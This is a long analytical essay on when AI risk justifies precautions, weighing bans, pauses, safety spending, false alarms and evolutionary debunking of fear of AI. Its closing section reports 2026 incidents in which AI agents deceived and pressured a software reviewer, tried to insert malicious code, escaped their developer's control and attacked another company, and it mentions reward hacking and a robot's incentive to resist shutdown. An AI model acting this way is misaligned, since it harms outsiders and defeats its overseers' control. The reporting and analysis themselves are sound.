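Price's aviation benchmark of 1 in 10 million is the right threshold for a precaution that costs a ten-millionth of the loss. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a ten-millionth of that is $8 billion. An $8 billion research programme that removed the danger would therefore be justified at a risk of 1 in 10 million. Halting AI development would cost far more, so the risk would have to be much higher to justify it.

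Price also argues that anyone who wants to set the danger aside carries the heavier burden of proof, as the prosecution does in a criminal trial. But a government can choose among many precautions, unlike a court, which has only two verdicts. Price is right about people who oppose even studying the danger, since studying it costs little. Somebody who opposes an indefinite ban only has to prove that the ban would cost too much, fail too often or do too much harm, not that AI is safe.

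### What people lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about delay depending on whose lives he counts. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses at least ten trillion possible human lives, yet he concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. By his estimate, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million.

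In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people already alive. He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could defeat ageing and raise this to 1,400. If launching it would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below 97 percent.

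The threshold formula gives the same answer. Each person loses 1,360 years of life from a needless ban and 40 from a fatal launch. A false alarm is therefore 34 times as bad as a miss, the reverse of what Price assumes. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the threshold for a ban would be 33 percent.

A delay loses much less than a ban because people who survive the delay still get the benefits. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5 percent of people die each year of delay, and the risk from launching falls by a fixed percentage a year as safety research advances. The thresholds below follow from his formula, and the best waiting times come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

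| Yearly fall in the risk from launching | Risk above which any wait is worthwhile | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The threshold for waiting drops from 69 percent to 1 percent solely because researchers make faster progress. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system they can test directly, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

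His two papers imply very different thresholds for taking the same precaution. Suppose a ten-year delay would remove the whole risk. If we count only existing people, the delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 21 percent, because some 22 percent of them would die during it. The threshold falls to about 1 in 100 million if we count everyone who might ever live. Evidence about AI could not settle this disagreement, because it is about whose lives to count.

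Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that people alive today also care whether humanity survives. For somebody who values humanity's survival a hundred times as much as her own 1,400-year life, the threshold for a ban falls from 97 percent to about 1 percent. Others complained that Bostrom hadn't properly compared superintelligence with ordinary medical progress, but this affects the threshold less. Even if medicine alone would give people another 200 years, the threshold would still be 86 percent. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a call to rush ahead, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom told critics that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse that view as a whole.

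### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In his main model, society either adopts advanced AI, with a one-time risk that it kills everyone, or never adopts it. Consumption grows by 2 percent a year without AI, and with AI it either grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite at once.

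The answer depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling. These are the highest risks at which Jones's society should adopt AI:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
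| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth isn't worth an 8 percent risk of extinction. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth six times what an average American consumes in a year. At this γ, that puts the average American's well-being at 6 on a scale whose ceiling is 7. Infinite wealth can therefore add only 1 unit, while extinction takes away 6, so the highest risk worth taking would be 1/7, or 14 percent. But ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that unit without AI. At Jones's discount rate, this halves the gain from AI and lowers the threshold to 7.1 percent.

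Longer lives change the result because the ceiling doesn't limit their value. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy in the model doubles from 100 to 200 years, and people should accept a risk of more than 25 percent even when γ is 3. Caring more about future generations then makes Jones's society willing to accept more risk, since those generations would live longer too. If it discounts the future much less, it should accept a risk of about 90 percent.

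That seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which concern for future people favours extreme patience. The difference is that the society in Jones's model can't wait for AI to become safer and adopt it later. Jones acknowledges that delaying until the risk is lower may be best. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though he notes that many people would disagree. His high cutoffs are therefore evidence against giving up AI forever, but much weaker evidence against delaying it for a few years.

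A much lower risk is enough to justify spending money on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the same $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. As a rough comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its output in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

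His baseline is a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of output every year, even without counting future generations. In 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, and it was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs.

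In a third of the runs, though, the right amount to spend was zero. By Jones's approximation, spending is worthwhile in the baseline case only if the risk is above about 0.3 percent. If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, the threshold would be about 1.7 percent. Jones's effectiveness figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured how much risk a given amount of safety research removes.

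### When safety makes a disaster worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures might increase the harm from AI. They imagine a rock climber, four feet up and certain to fall, who asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she would climb higher and die from the fall instead of breaking a few bones. They suggest that safety measures may similarly postpone the first serious AI failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more damage.

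Suppose AI will cause 10,000 deaths if it fails soon, and a million if safeguards delay the failure. If it is certain to fail either way, the safeguards cause 990,000 more deaths. But if the safeguards cut the chance that it ever fails to 0.5 percent, the expected number of deaths falls to 5,000. Safeguards that multiply the damage by 100 are therefore worthwhile only if they cut the chance of failure to below 1 percent.

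Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can do this well. They argue that safety depends on fallible people, that near-perfect control is much harder to achieve than destruction, and that even if safety usually keeps pace with danger, it could fall behind for a while with terrible results. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a disaster certain. A constant 1 percent chance of disaster a year gives a 63 percent chance over a century, but if the yearly chance halves every decade, the total never reaches 20 percent.

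Cappelen and colleagues also consider a reply about disasters that would happen anyway. In one example, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack fifteen times larger, but it also saves 2,000 lives. So if the later disasters will happen regardless, it is a mistake to minimise the size of the first. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but question whether anyone could be so sure about later AI disasters.

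Their argument applies only to measures that help developers keep building more powerful systems. They would support giving the climber handles that also slow her fall, though they would rather persuade her to climb down. If they are right, there is a stronger case for limiting AI's power and a weaker one for safeguards that let developers keep increasing it.

In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), selfish developers who care about their own survival accept larger gambles than humanity should. Sharing safety techniques with them may therefore not reduce the overall risk, even if the techniques work as intended. For example, a developer who launches whenever the risk is below Bostrom's 97 percent holds back at 98 percent. If someone gives him a technique that lowers the risk to 96 percent, he launches, and everyone else's risk from his system rises from zero to 96 percent.

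### When the precaution is dangerous

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or to military projects if the pause exempts them. Computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause might become totalitarian or never lift the pause.

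A pause may not reduce risk if a less careful rival is likely to launch first. Suppose a careful company's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's system has a 6 percent chance. A pause would cut the careful company's risk to 1 percent, but if there is a 40 percent chance that the rival launches first during the pause, the overall risk rises to 3 percent. The pause lowers the overall risk only if the rival's chance of launching first is below 20 percent.

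For this reason, Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, and he says any current lead is only a few months. An international agreement could last longer and would stop rivals from taking the lead, but it would need stronger enforcement.

Launching AI and pausing it could both lead to dangerous concentrations of power. One commenter on Bostrom's paper feared that powerful people will make AI obey them and then dominate everyone else forever, which he considered worse than extinction. If he is right, a launch could be much worse than Bostrom's 40 lost years per person. But a pause could lead to the same result if it leaves a few governments in control of the most advanced systems.

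The legal scholar Cass Sunstein turned this kind of worry into a general objection to the precautionary principle. The strong form of the principle is that people should avoid any activity that might cause serious harm, even without proof. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein argues that this forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power to avoid accidents may burn more coal, which the principle also forbids.

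The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle needs a consistency requirement, under which the standard of evidence used to justify a precaution must not also rule that precaution out. Suppose a campaigner wants to ban advanced AI because there is a plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. If there is also a plausible way for the ban to produce a permanent dictatorship, she can't rely on that standard. She could still rely on a stricter one, such as experimental evidence, if the danger from AI meets it and the danger from the ban doesn't.

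Steel's reply keeps the principle from forbidding everything. It also requires anyone who invokes the principle to investigate the dangers of the precaution as seriously as those of AI. If both dangers meet every standard she tries, the principle doesn't determine what she should do, and she has to compare their probabilities and sizes.

### What false alarms do to later warnings

A false alarm may also make people less willing to act on the next warning. Bostrom mentions this both for a pause that comes too early and for warnings that people ignore without a catastrophe following. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory for his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect a painful electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time.

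In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied how false alarms affect people's actions, rather than their fear, in an experiment with 354 participants. In each round, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer, then decided whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a larger penalty if ice formed. Participants whose advice included many false alarms followed it less often and made worse decisions. The effect was statistically significant but moderate, and slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions.

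Evidence from real disasters supports this. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) reports that people become less likely to act in advance of hazards with a high rate of false alarms. A 2009 study it cites, by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, estimated that American tornadoes killed 12 to 29 percent more people in places where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. However, places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that affect the number of deaths.

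Results for drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds whether or not the sounds were fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that false alarms reduce compliance, while others found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

Suppose the company described at the start, whose threshold was 5 percent, expects one more dangerous model later, and a false alarm now would make its managers 5 percentage points less likely to heed a warning about that model. Since a miss does $190 million of harm, the lower chance of heeding the warning adds $9.5 million to the $10 million cost of a false alarm. This raises the threshold to 9.3 percent.

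But misses damage trust too. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* contrasts a 1976 evacuation around a Caribbean volcano, which people later judged justified although no major eruption followed, with the failure to warn people near Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, which brought lasting criticism. If a miss did another $190 million of harm by discrediting the company's testers, the company's threshold would fall back to about 5 percent. Fear of losing trust through a false alarm therefore isn't always a reason to stay quiet. The road-salting experiment also suggests that testers could protect trust with less harm by stating the probability than by raising the threshold. A tester who reports an 8 percent chance of danger isn't proved wrong if the model turns out to be harmless.

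### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If a large enough loss can justify acting on a small probability, somebody could demand almost anything by describing a large enough loss. Bostrom made this point in his 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of happy days. Pascal doesn't believe him but can't give the story a probability of exactly zero. However small the probability is, the mugger can promise enough happy days that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

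One solution is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley Monton defended this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion as his own cutoff. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon had proposed 1 in 10,000. The choice of cutoff matters a great deal. A precaution that lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in a billion saves eight lives on average, and people would count those lives under Monton's cutoff but not under Buffon's.

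Hayden Wilkinson argued in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting such gambles also has strange consequences. Suppose a person can either save one life for certain or take a 99.9 percent chance of saving vastly more. She should probably take the chance. By the same reasoning, she should keep accepting slightly lower probabilities of much larger benefits. After 20,000 such steps, she has traded a certain rescue for about a 1 in 500 million chance of an unimaginably large benefit. To avoid this result, she must at some step refuse a tiny drop in probability, however much the benefit grows, or accept every step but still prefer the certain rescue to the final gamble.

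One way to refuse Pascal's mugger is to deny that benefits can keep growing in value. In Jones's model with γ at 2, well-being can never rise more than a sixth above today's level, so no mugger could promise Pascal enough wealth. But a limit on the value of one person's wealth doesn't limit the value of saving more people, and Wilkinson's argument is about total value.

A small chance of an enormous outcome can be a reason for speed as well as caution. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom considers a 1 percent chance that people alive today could live for billions of subjective years if technology advances quickly enough. He thinks even a small chance of such a life could have an astronomical expected value, which would give people who care mainly about existing lives a reason to hurry. Anyone who takes tiny probabilities of enormous losses from AI into account has to treat tiny probabilities of enormous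 gains the same way.

Price accepts that Pascal's mugging is a reasonable objection to his rule, but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer as far as the danger itself is concerned, because someone who puts it at 5 percent doesn't need a special theory of small probabilities to take it seriously.

One precaution may still make only a tiny difference. Suppose each of 1,000 companies could lower the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 by testing its models more carefully. Under Buffon's cutoff, every company would ignore its own contribution, and together they would forgo a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk. A regulator deciding for all 1,000 could weigh that total reduction against the cost of the tests in the ordinary way.

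## Whether an evolved tendency to fear discredits concern about AI

Some writers argue that people should lower their credence in an AI catastrophe because that credence comes from an evolved fear. Natural selection gave humans a quick fear of strangers and predators, they say, and AI triggers it by mistake. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, which concludes that a belief is unjustified because its cause does not track the truth.

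The smoke detector principle seems to support these writers, because if a good defence system gives many false alarms, fear of AI could easily be one of them. But someone who fears AI may have other reasons to think it dangerous, and those reasons may be good even if her fear is unreliable.

### Strangers, rivals and descendants

The evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint set out the argument in 2017 in an essay for Quillette, *Irrational AI-nxiety*. Before there were courts and laws, he writes, unfamiliar people were always a potential threat, so selection favoured wariness at even small signs of them, such as tracks or an abandoned campsite. The fear should grow with the strangers' apparent power, which may be why people worry most about very capable AI. Clint argues that the fear extends beyond humans, since people imagine aliens and ghosts as hostile without good reason. He expects AI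 to be more like dogs, which people bred to serve them, and predicts that it "will have whatever emotions we wish to give it".

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, trace the fear to a different part of human history. In *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay for Scientific American, they argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because intelligence was the key to social dominance among our primate ancestors. The psychologist Steven Pinker had already complained that stories of AI doom "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence", a line Shermer (2017) quotes in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*.

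The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* that humans distrust whatever differs from them. This often makes sense, because unfamiliar things are harder to predict. But Hanson regards future AIs as our descendants, and natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, even very different ones. Our ancestors rarely had a chance to help anyone beyond their great-grandchildren, so they never evolved an instinct to do so. Hanson concludes that our wariness of AI is misplaced.

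Zador and LeCun also give a reason to think that AI won't seek power. AI systems never went through natural selection, they write, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Unlike a debunking argument, which is about the people who are afraid, this argument is about AI itself and would be just as strong if nobody feared AI.

### What a debunking argument has to show

A belief isn't unjustified just because evolution caused it. Every belief has a cause, and some causes are good reasons. Katia Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* gives the crude version of the opposing argument: you believe something only because you evolved to, so you aren't justified in believing it. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White gives an example of a cause that also justifies a belief. He believes that a man called Tom has a baby son because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen.

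Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, states the argument more carefully, with two premises:

1. Some process explains why a person holds the belief.
2. That process does not track the truth.

If both are true, the belief is unjustified. For example, someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin has no reason to trust the result.

Kahane sets a high standard for the first premise. If Einstein had been a more talented musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but this casts no doubt on relativity. An irrelevant cause undermines a belief only if it leaves no room for evidence and argument to contribute to the belief. Even then, the person may have found good reasons later and may now hold the belief because of them.

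Kahane also stresses that debunking is purely negative. A successful debunking argument could show that someone isn't justified in believing AI is dangerous, but it couldn't show that AI is safe.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) uses an imaginary experiment to show what a good debunking argument looks like. Participants watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy, and become convinced that the therapy works. The experimenters then reveal that half of the videos contained hidden cues that made viewers misread the data. A participant who doesn't know which video she saw should become less confident, even if hers had no hidden cues. She can't rely on how convincing the data looked, because the cues would have made the data look just as convincing.

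Vavova concludes that a person should revise a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason to think she is mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. This principle doesn't require people to give up every belief with an irrelevant cause, since that would leave them with almost no beliefs.

### Do people inherit a fear of AI?

Our ancestors never met an AI system, so any inherited fear must be a broader one that AI triggers. Fox thinks that people learn many of the biases that error management theorists call inherited. He allows that some biases of perception and emotion may be innate, such as the tendency to see an approaching spider as moving faster than an approaching rubber ball. But he argues that people learn their biases about things they can't readily perceive, such as whether a man is being honest.

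Fox's evidence is that these biases vary with a person's circumstances. Haselton and Buss had proposed that women evolved to doubt men's willingness to commit. Fox cites later studies in which neither women past menopause nor women strongly interested in a committed relationship showed this doubt. These findings are consistent with the biases being learned, but an inherited mechanism could also respond to age and circumstances. Fox accepts that his own theory, like the one he criticises, rests on a weak inference from what selection might have favoured.

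People can see a spider, but they can't see whether an AI model is dangerous. So on Fox's account, they would have to learn the belief that AI is dangerous, even if they inherit the fearful reaction that accompanies it. There is little direct evidence for an inherited bias about AI. Efferson and colleagues tried to trigger a fear of hidden agents with threatening words and detected no effect.

Some people may have learned the fear from fiction. Wilson, Rauwolf and Bryson (2021) cite a study by Liang and Lee, who found that exposure to science fiction predicts fear of AI even after accounting for demographic differences. The correlation doesn't establish whether the exposure or the fear came first, since people who already find robots unsettling may be drawn to films about them.

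A fear of AI learned only from *The Terminator* is no better justified than an instinctive one. But if people learn their beliefs about AI, some of them may have learned from evidence, and Clint's explanation doesn't account for that possibility.

### Does the belief rest on the fear?

An evolved tendency to fear probably does discredit some people's concern about AI. In her article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent discusses the golem, a creature of Jewish legend that people make from clay and bring to life. She argues that people see the golem as rebellious and threatening because they confuse their own fear with menace. Someone who expects AI to turn on us only because thinking machines feel sinister is making the same mistake, and the debunking argument should persuade her to give up that belief. It should also persuade anyone who assumes that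 a clever machine must want to rule because clever, ambitious men often do. Berent concedes that her argument doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

Many researchers who worry about losing control of AI do not assume that it will crave power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a capable enough robot would have a reason to prevent this even without a survival instinct. Russell's argument may fail, perhaps because engineers will find a way to build robots that don't resist. But Zador and LeCun's observation that AI never evolved doesn't refute it, because the robot's reason for staying on comes from its task.

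AI may become subject to natural selection. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses work by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that AI systems capable of evolving might pose risks long before they reach human-level intelligence. If they are right, knowing about evolution can be a reason to worry more about AI.

People can also worry about AI for reasons unrelated to hostile machines. *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017), a neurologist's reply to Clint in Quillette, agrees that people's fear of killer robots is irrational. But the neurologist still fears AI and thinks that relying on it weakens memory and concentration. Much of the evidence in the reply is about internet use in general, so it supports this fear only weakly, but wariness of strangers doesn't explain the fear either.

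A critic might answer that frightened people invent arguments to justify a fear they already had, and Kahane takes this possibility seriously. He distinguishes a person who looks for good reasons after forming a belief from one whose reasons come from the same bias as the belief. He also distinguishes whether a belief is justified from whether it could be justified. A frightened person who accepts Russell's argument without checking it may be unjustified even if the argument is sound. But people who don't share her fear can check the published argument, and they have to find a faulty step to reject it.

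An inherited fear also can't by itself explain why people disagree about AI. Clint, LeCun and Hanson have the same distant ancestors as the people they criticise. To explain the disagreement, they would need to show that the fear is stronger in people who worry about AI, or that those people are worse at correcting for it.

According to Vavova, White thinks that learning that a belief has an irrelevant cause should trouble us only because it alerts us to disagreement. On his view, if a researcher and her equally informed colleagues learn that they disagree about AI risk, they may all need to become less confident, regardless of how their fears evolved. Vavova disagrees, because a bias that everyone shared would still make everyone's beliefs unreliable. If she is right, a universal fear of AI could be a problem even if nobody disputed the danger, but a critic would still need evidence that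 the fear makes people's judgments about AI unreliable.

### Does the fear go wrong with AI?

Kahane was writing about moral beliefs. Critics can argue that natural selection favoured those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Fear of attack is different, because running away helps an animal only if the danger is sometimes real. Selection therefore favoured fears that had some connection to real danger. Clint agrees that our ancestors had good reason to be wary of strangers, so he has to show that this wariness is misplaced with AI.

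Ghosts are a good example for Clint because they don't exist, so every fear of a ghost is a false alarm. Aliens are a worse example because nobody has met one, so nobody can say whether fearing them is a mistake. Clint also mentions the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, where visitors' palms sweat although they are safe. But they can be confident of their safety because engineers designed the glass to hold them. An evolutionary explanation of their fear would be equally true if they were standing on a rotten plank, so it can't show whether they are safe.

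Clint's own account also partly connects the fear to danger. He thinks the fear grows with the apparent capability of whatever people fear, and a more capable AI system can do more damage if something goes wrong. The fear could still be far too strong.

Hanson's version has a similar gap. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs it in three steps. First, people who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to do things like kill everyone, or to have values that would make the future worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, their greater fear is therefore an arbitrary preference for their own group. Carlsmith points out that the second step is crucial, because if AIs really are more likely than future humans to kill everyone, it isn't prejudice to fear them more.

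The evolutionary story does not support that step. Even if natural selection would have favoured kindness toward our AI descendants, they might not be kind to us. One reader of *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* replied that humans also evolved to avoid predators, parasites and hostile tribes, and that people would be right to fear AIs that behaved more like these than like loving great-grandchildren.

Hanson defends the second step in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). He argues that innovation is usually gradual, that many competing organisations will supply AI, and that threats of punishment do more than kindness to keep people peaceful. He expects the companies that make AI and their customers to bear most of the losses when it misbehaves, which gives them a reason to test it carefully.

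These arguments are better grounds for lowering a credence than the evolutionary origin of our fears. The last argument is weakest for harms to outsiders. Hanson would deal with those by extending liability law and perhaps requiring insurance, which could work well for a data breach. But nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the threat of a lawsuit would do less to prevent one.

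### How much a feeling of alarm can prove

Suppose Clint is right that the fear is triggered far too easily. In the earlier snake example, an animal with poor eyesight fled from 99 percent of snakes and 89 percent of sticks. If a person's fear of new technology is equally unreliable, she feels alarmed by 99 percent of dangerous technologies and 89 percent of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio of her alarm is 0.99/0.89, or about 1.1. If she would otherwise put the chance of some AI danger at 1 percent, feeling alarmed should raise her estimate to about 1.1 percent.

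She may have been giving her alarm much more weight than this. If she thought the alarm was twenty times as likely when a danger is real as when it isn't, her credence would have risen from 1 percent to 17 percent. Learning how unreliable the alarm is should lower her credence to 1.1 percent. Debunking can therefore justify a large change of mind in someone who was relying on her feelings.

An evolved tendency to fear can't justify going below 1 percent, though, because that was her credence before she took her feelings into account. To go lower, she would need evidence that is more likely if AI is safe than if it is dangerous. Her alarm would be evidence of safety only if harmless technologies set it off more often than dangerous ones. Someone who concludes that AI is probably harmless because people fear it by instinct is mistaking weak evidence of danger for evidence of safety.

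With an alarm like this, feeling calm is more informative than feeling afraid. She would feel calm about 1 percent of dangerous technologies and 11 percent of harmless ones, so calm should lower a 1 percent credence to about 0.09 percent. But this assumes that her instincts respond to AI as well as the animal's eyes respond to snakes. Few people instinctively fear cigarettes. If modern dangers often fail to set off the alarm, feeling calm about AI is very weak evidence that it is safe.

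The number of frightened people doesn't add much evidence either. If ten people's alarms were independent, their combined likelihood ratio of about 2.9 would raise a 1 percent credence to 2.8 percent. But people who inherited the same tendency, or watched the same films, will often be alarmed together whether or not there is any danger. Kahane quotes a similar argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit, that if evolution would have given everyone an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that everyone has it is no reason to think it justified. Widespread public fear of AI is therefore weak evidence of danger, unless people have separate reasons for it.

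The step from 1 to 1.1 percent would change her decision about a precaution only if the threshold for taking it lies between those two figures. Explaining why she is afraid doesn't change any threshold, because it doesn't change how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm.

Boudry, Vlerick and McKay (2014) argue in *Can evolution get us off the hook?* that a person isn't rational for having a bias just because it helped our ancestors survive. They contrast biased belief with the caution of drivers, who fasten their seatbelts without expecting to crash. If a person wants precautions against AI because she has compared the present-day losses from a miss and a false alarm, the origin of her fear is irrelevant. But if she believes AI is dangerous only because she is afraid, the usefulness of fear to her ancestors doesn't justify her belief.

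### Incentives, attention and reassurance

Other critics explain warnings about AI without appealing to evolution. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in his newsletter The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that companies that train large models can use fear to win regulations that burden their competitors. Entrepreneurs, he adds, can impress investors by saying their technology is so powerful it might destroy the world. He has also seen people praised for mild warnings go on to make stronger ones, then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said.

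James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, puts more weight on how fear attracts attention. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones and that companies and commentators have learned to exploit this.

These mainly explain why people issue warnings. A listener who knows that a speaker profits from fear has good reason to discount his word, but not evidence that she can check herself. Ng largely agrees. He says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that arguments about the substance matter most.

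Lewis treats it as settled that the people giving warnings are wrong ("The question is not whether they are right, since they are not") and asks why they give them. He does list past predictions that failed, including mass famine and overpopulation. These failures are some evidence that new warnings are exaggerated, but a list of failures can't show how often warnings come true.

One item on the list also supports the opposite conclusion. Lewis mentions a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and counts this as an error because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization has estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overstated the toll, but the warning was not a false alarm.

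Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking, and people who dismiss the danger from AI are easy to debunk. Companies that sell AI gain when customers and regulators feel reassured, and LeCun worked for a company that was developing it. Ng describes himself as strongly in favour of open-source software, which some safety rules would restrict. Hanson calls today's AIs our young and vulnerable "mind children". This description may arouse protective feelings, which are as much a product of evolution as fear of strangers. People can also be biased toward optimism about risks.

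None of this shows that LeCun, Ng or Hanson is wrong. A listener who discounts what worried people say because of their instincts and incentives should discount what reassuring people say just as much. She then has to rely on evidence about AI, as she would have if she had never heard about anyone's motives.

Clint gives an example of a bias unrelated to fear that misled experts. He writes that technology experts in the 1950s expected computers to walk and understand speech very soon, because human brains make these tasks seem easy. He says he knows of nobody qualified to predict the future of AI. This warning is reasonable, but it applies equally to his own prediction that AI will have whatever temperament we choose.

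### AI agents that misbehaved in 2026

Some evidence about that prediction now comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI discovered that AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who reviewed it. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

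Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in 44 runs.

OpenAI had a more serious incident the same month, when its agents escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In its own technical report, OpenAI says that reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as its developers intended, is a common problem in training and testing. It also says that persistence is valuable in an agent but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers wanted.

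These incidents count against Clint's prediction, because neither company wanted its models to attack strangers. They also fit part of what Zador, LeCun and Pinker said. AISI attributes the incidents to the agents trying to complete their assigned task, which requires no lust for power. But an agent with no wish to dominate people can still harm them if doing so helps it finish a task.

AISI discusses several other possible explanations. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the rate of misconduct in its test can't be applied to ordinary products. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the problem by permitted means. That probably made misconduct more likely, but some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also hadn't told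 the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed this instruction.

An agent might also have believed the whole scenario was fictional. In August, AISI described the evidence on this as mixed. If the agent believed this, its actions are weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real.

The 19 actions are also weaker evidence than 19 separate incidents would be. Most of them were part of one agent's single line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

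Other evidence is more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for signs that they would sabotage research and confirmed no cases. When Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, it found that Mythos 5 performed unusually badly on tests of related behaviour, such as recklessness. It couldn't identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but found that this fault had become less common across its released models over time. That supports a modest version of Clint's view, in which developers can improve a model's temperament but can't choose it exactly.

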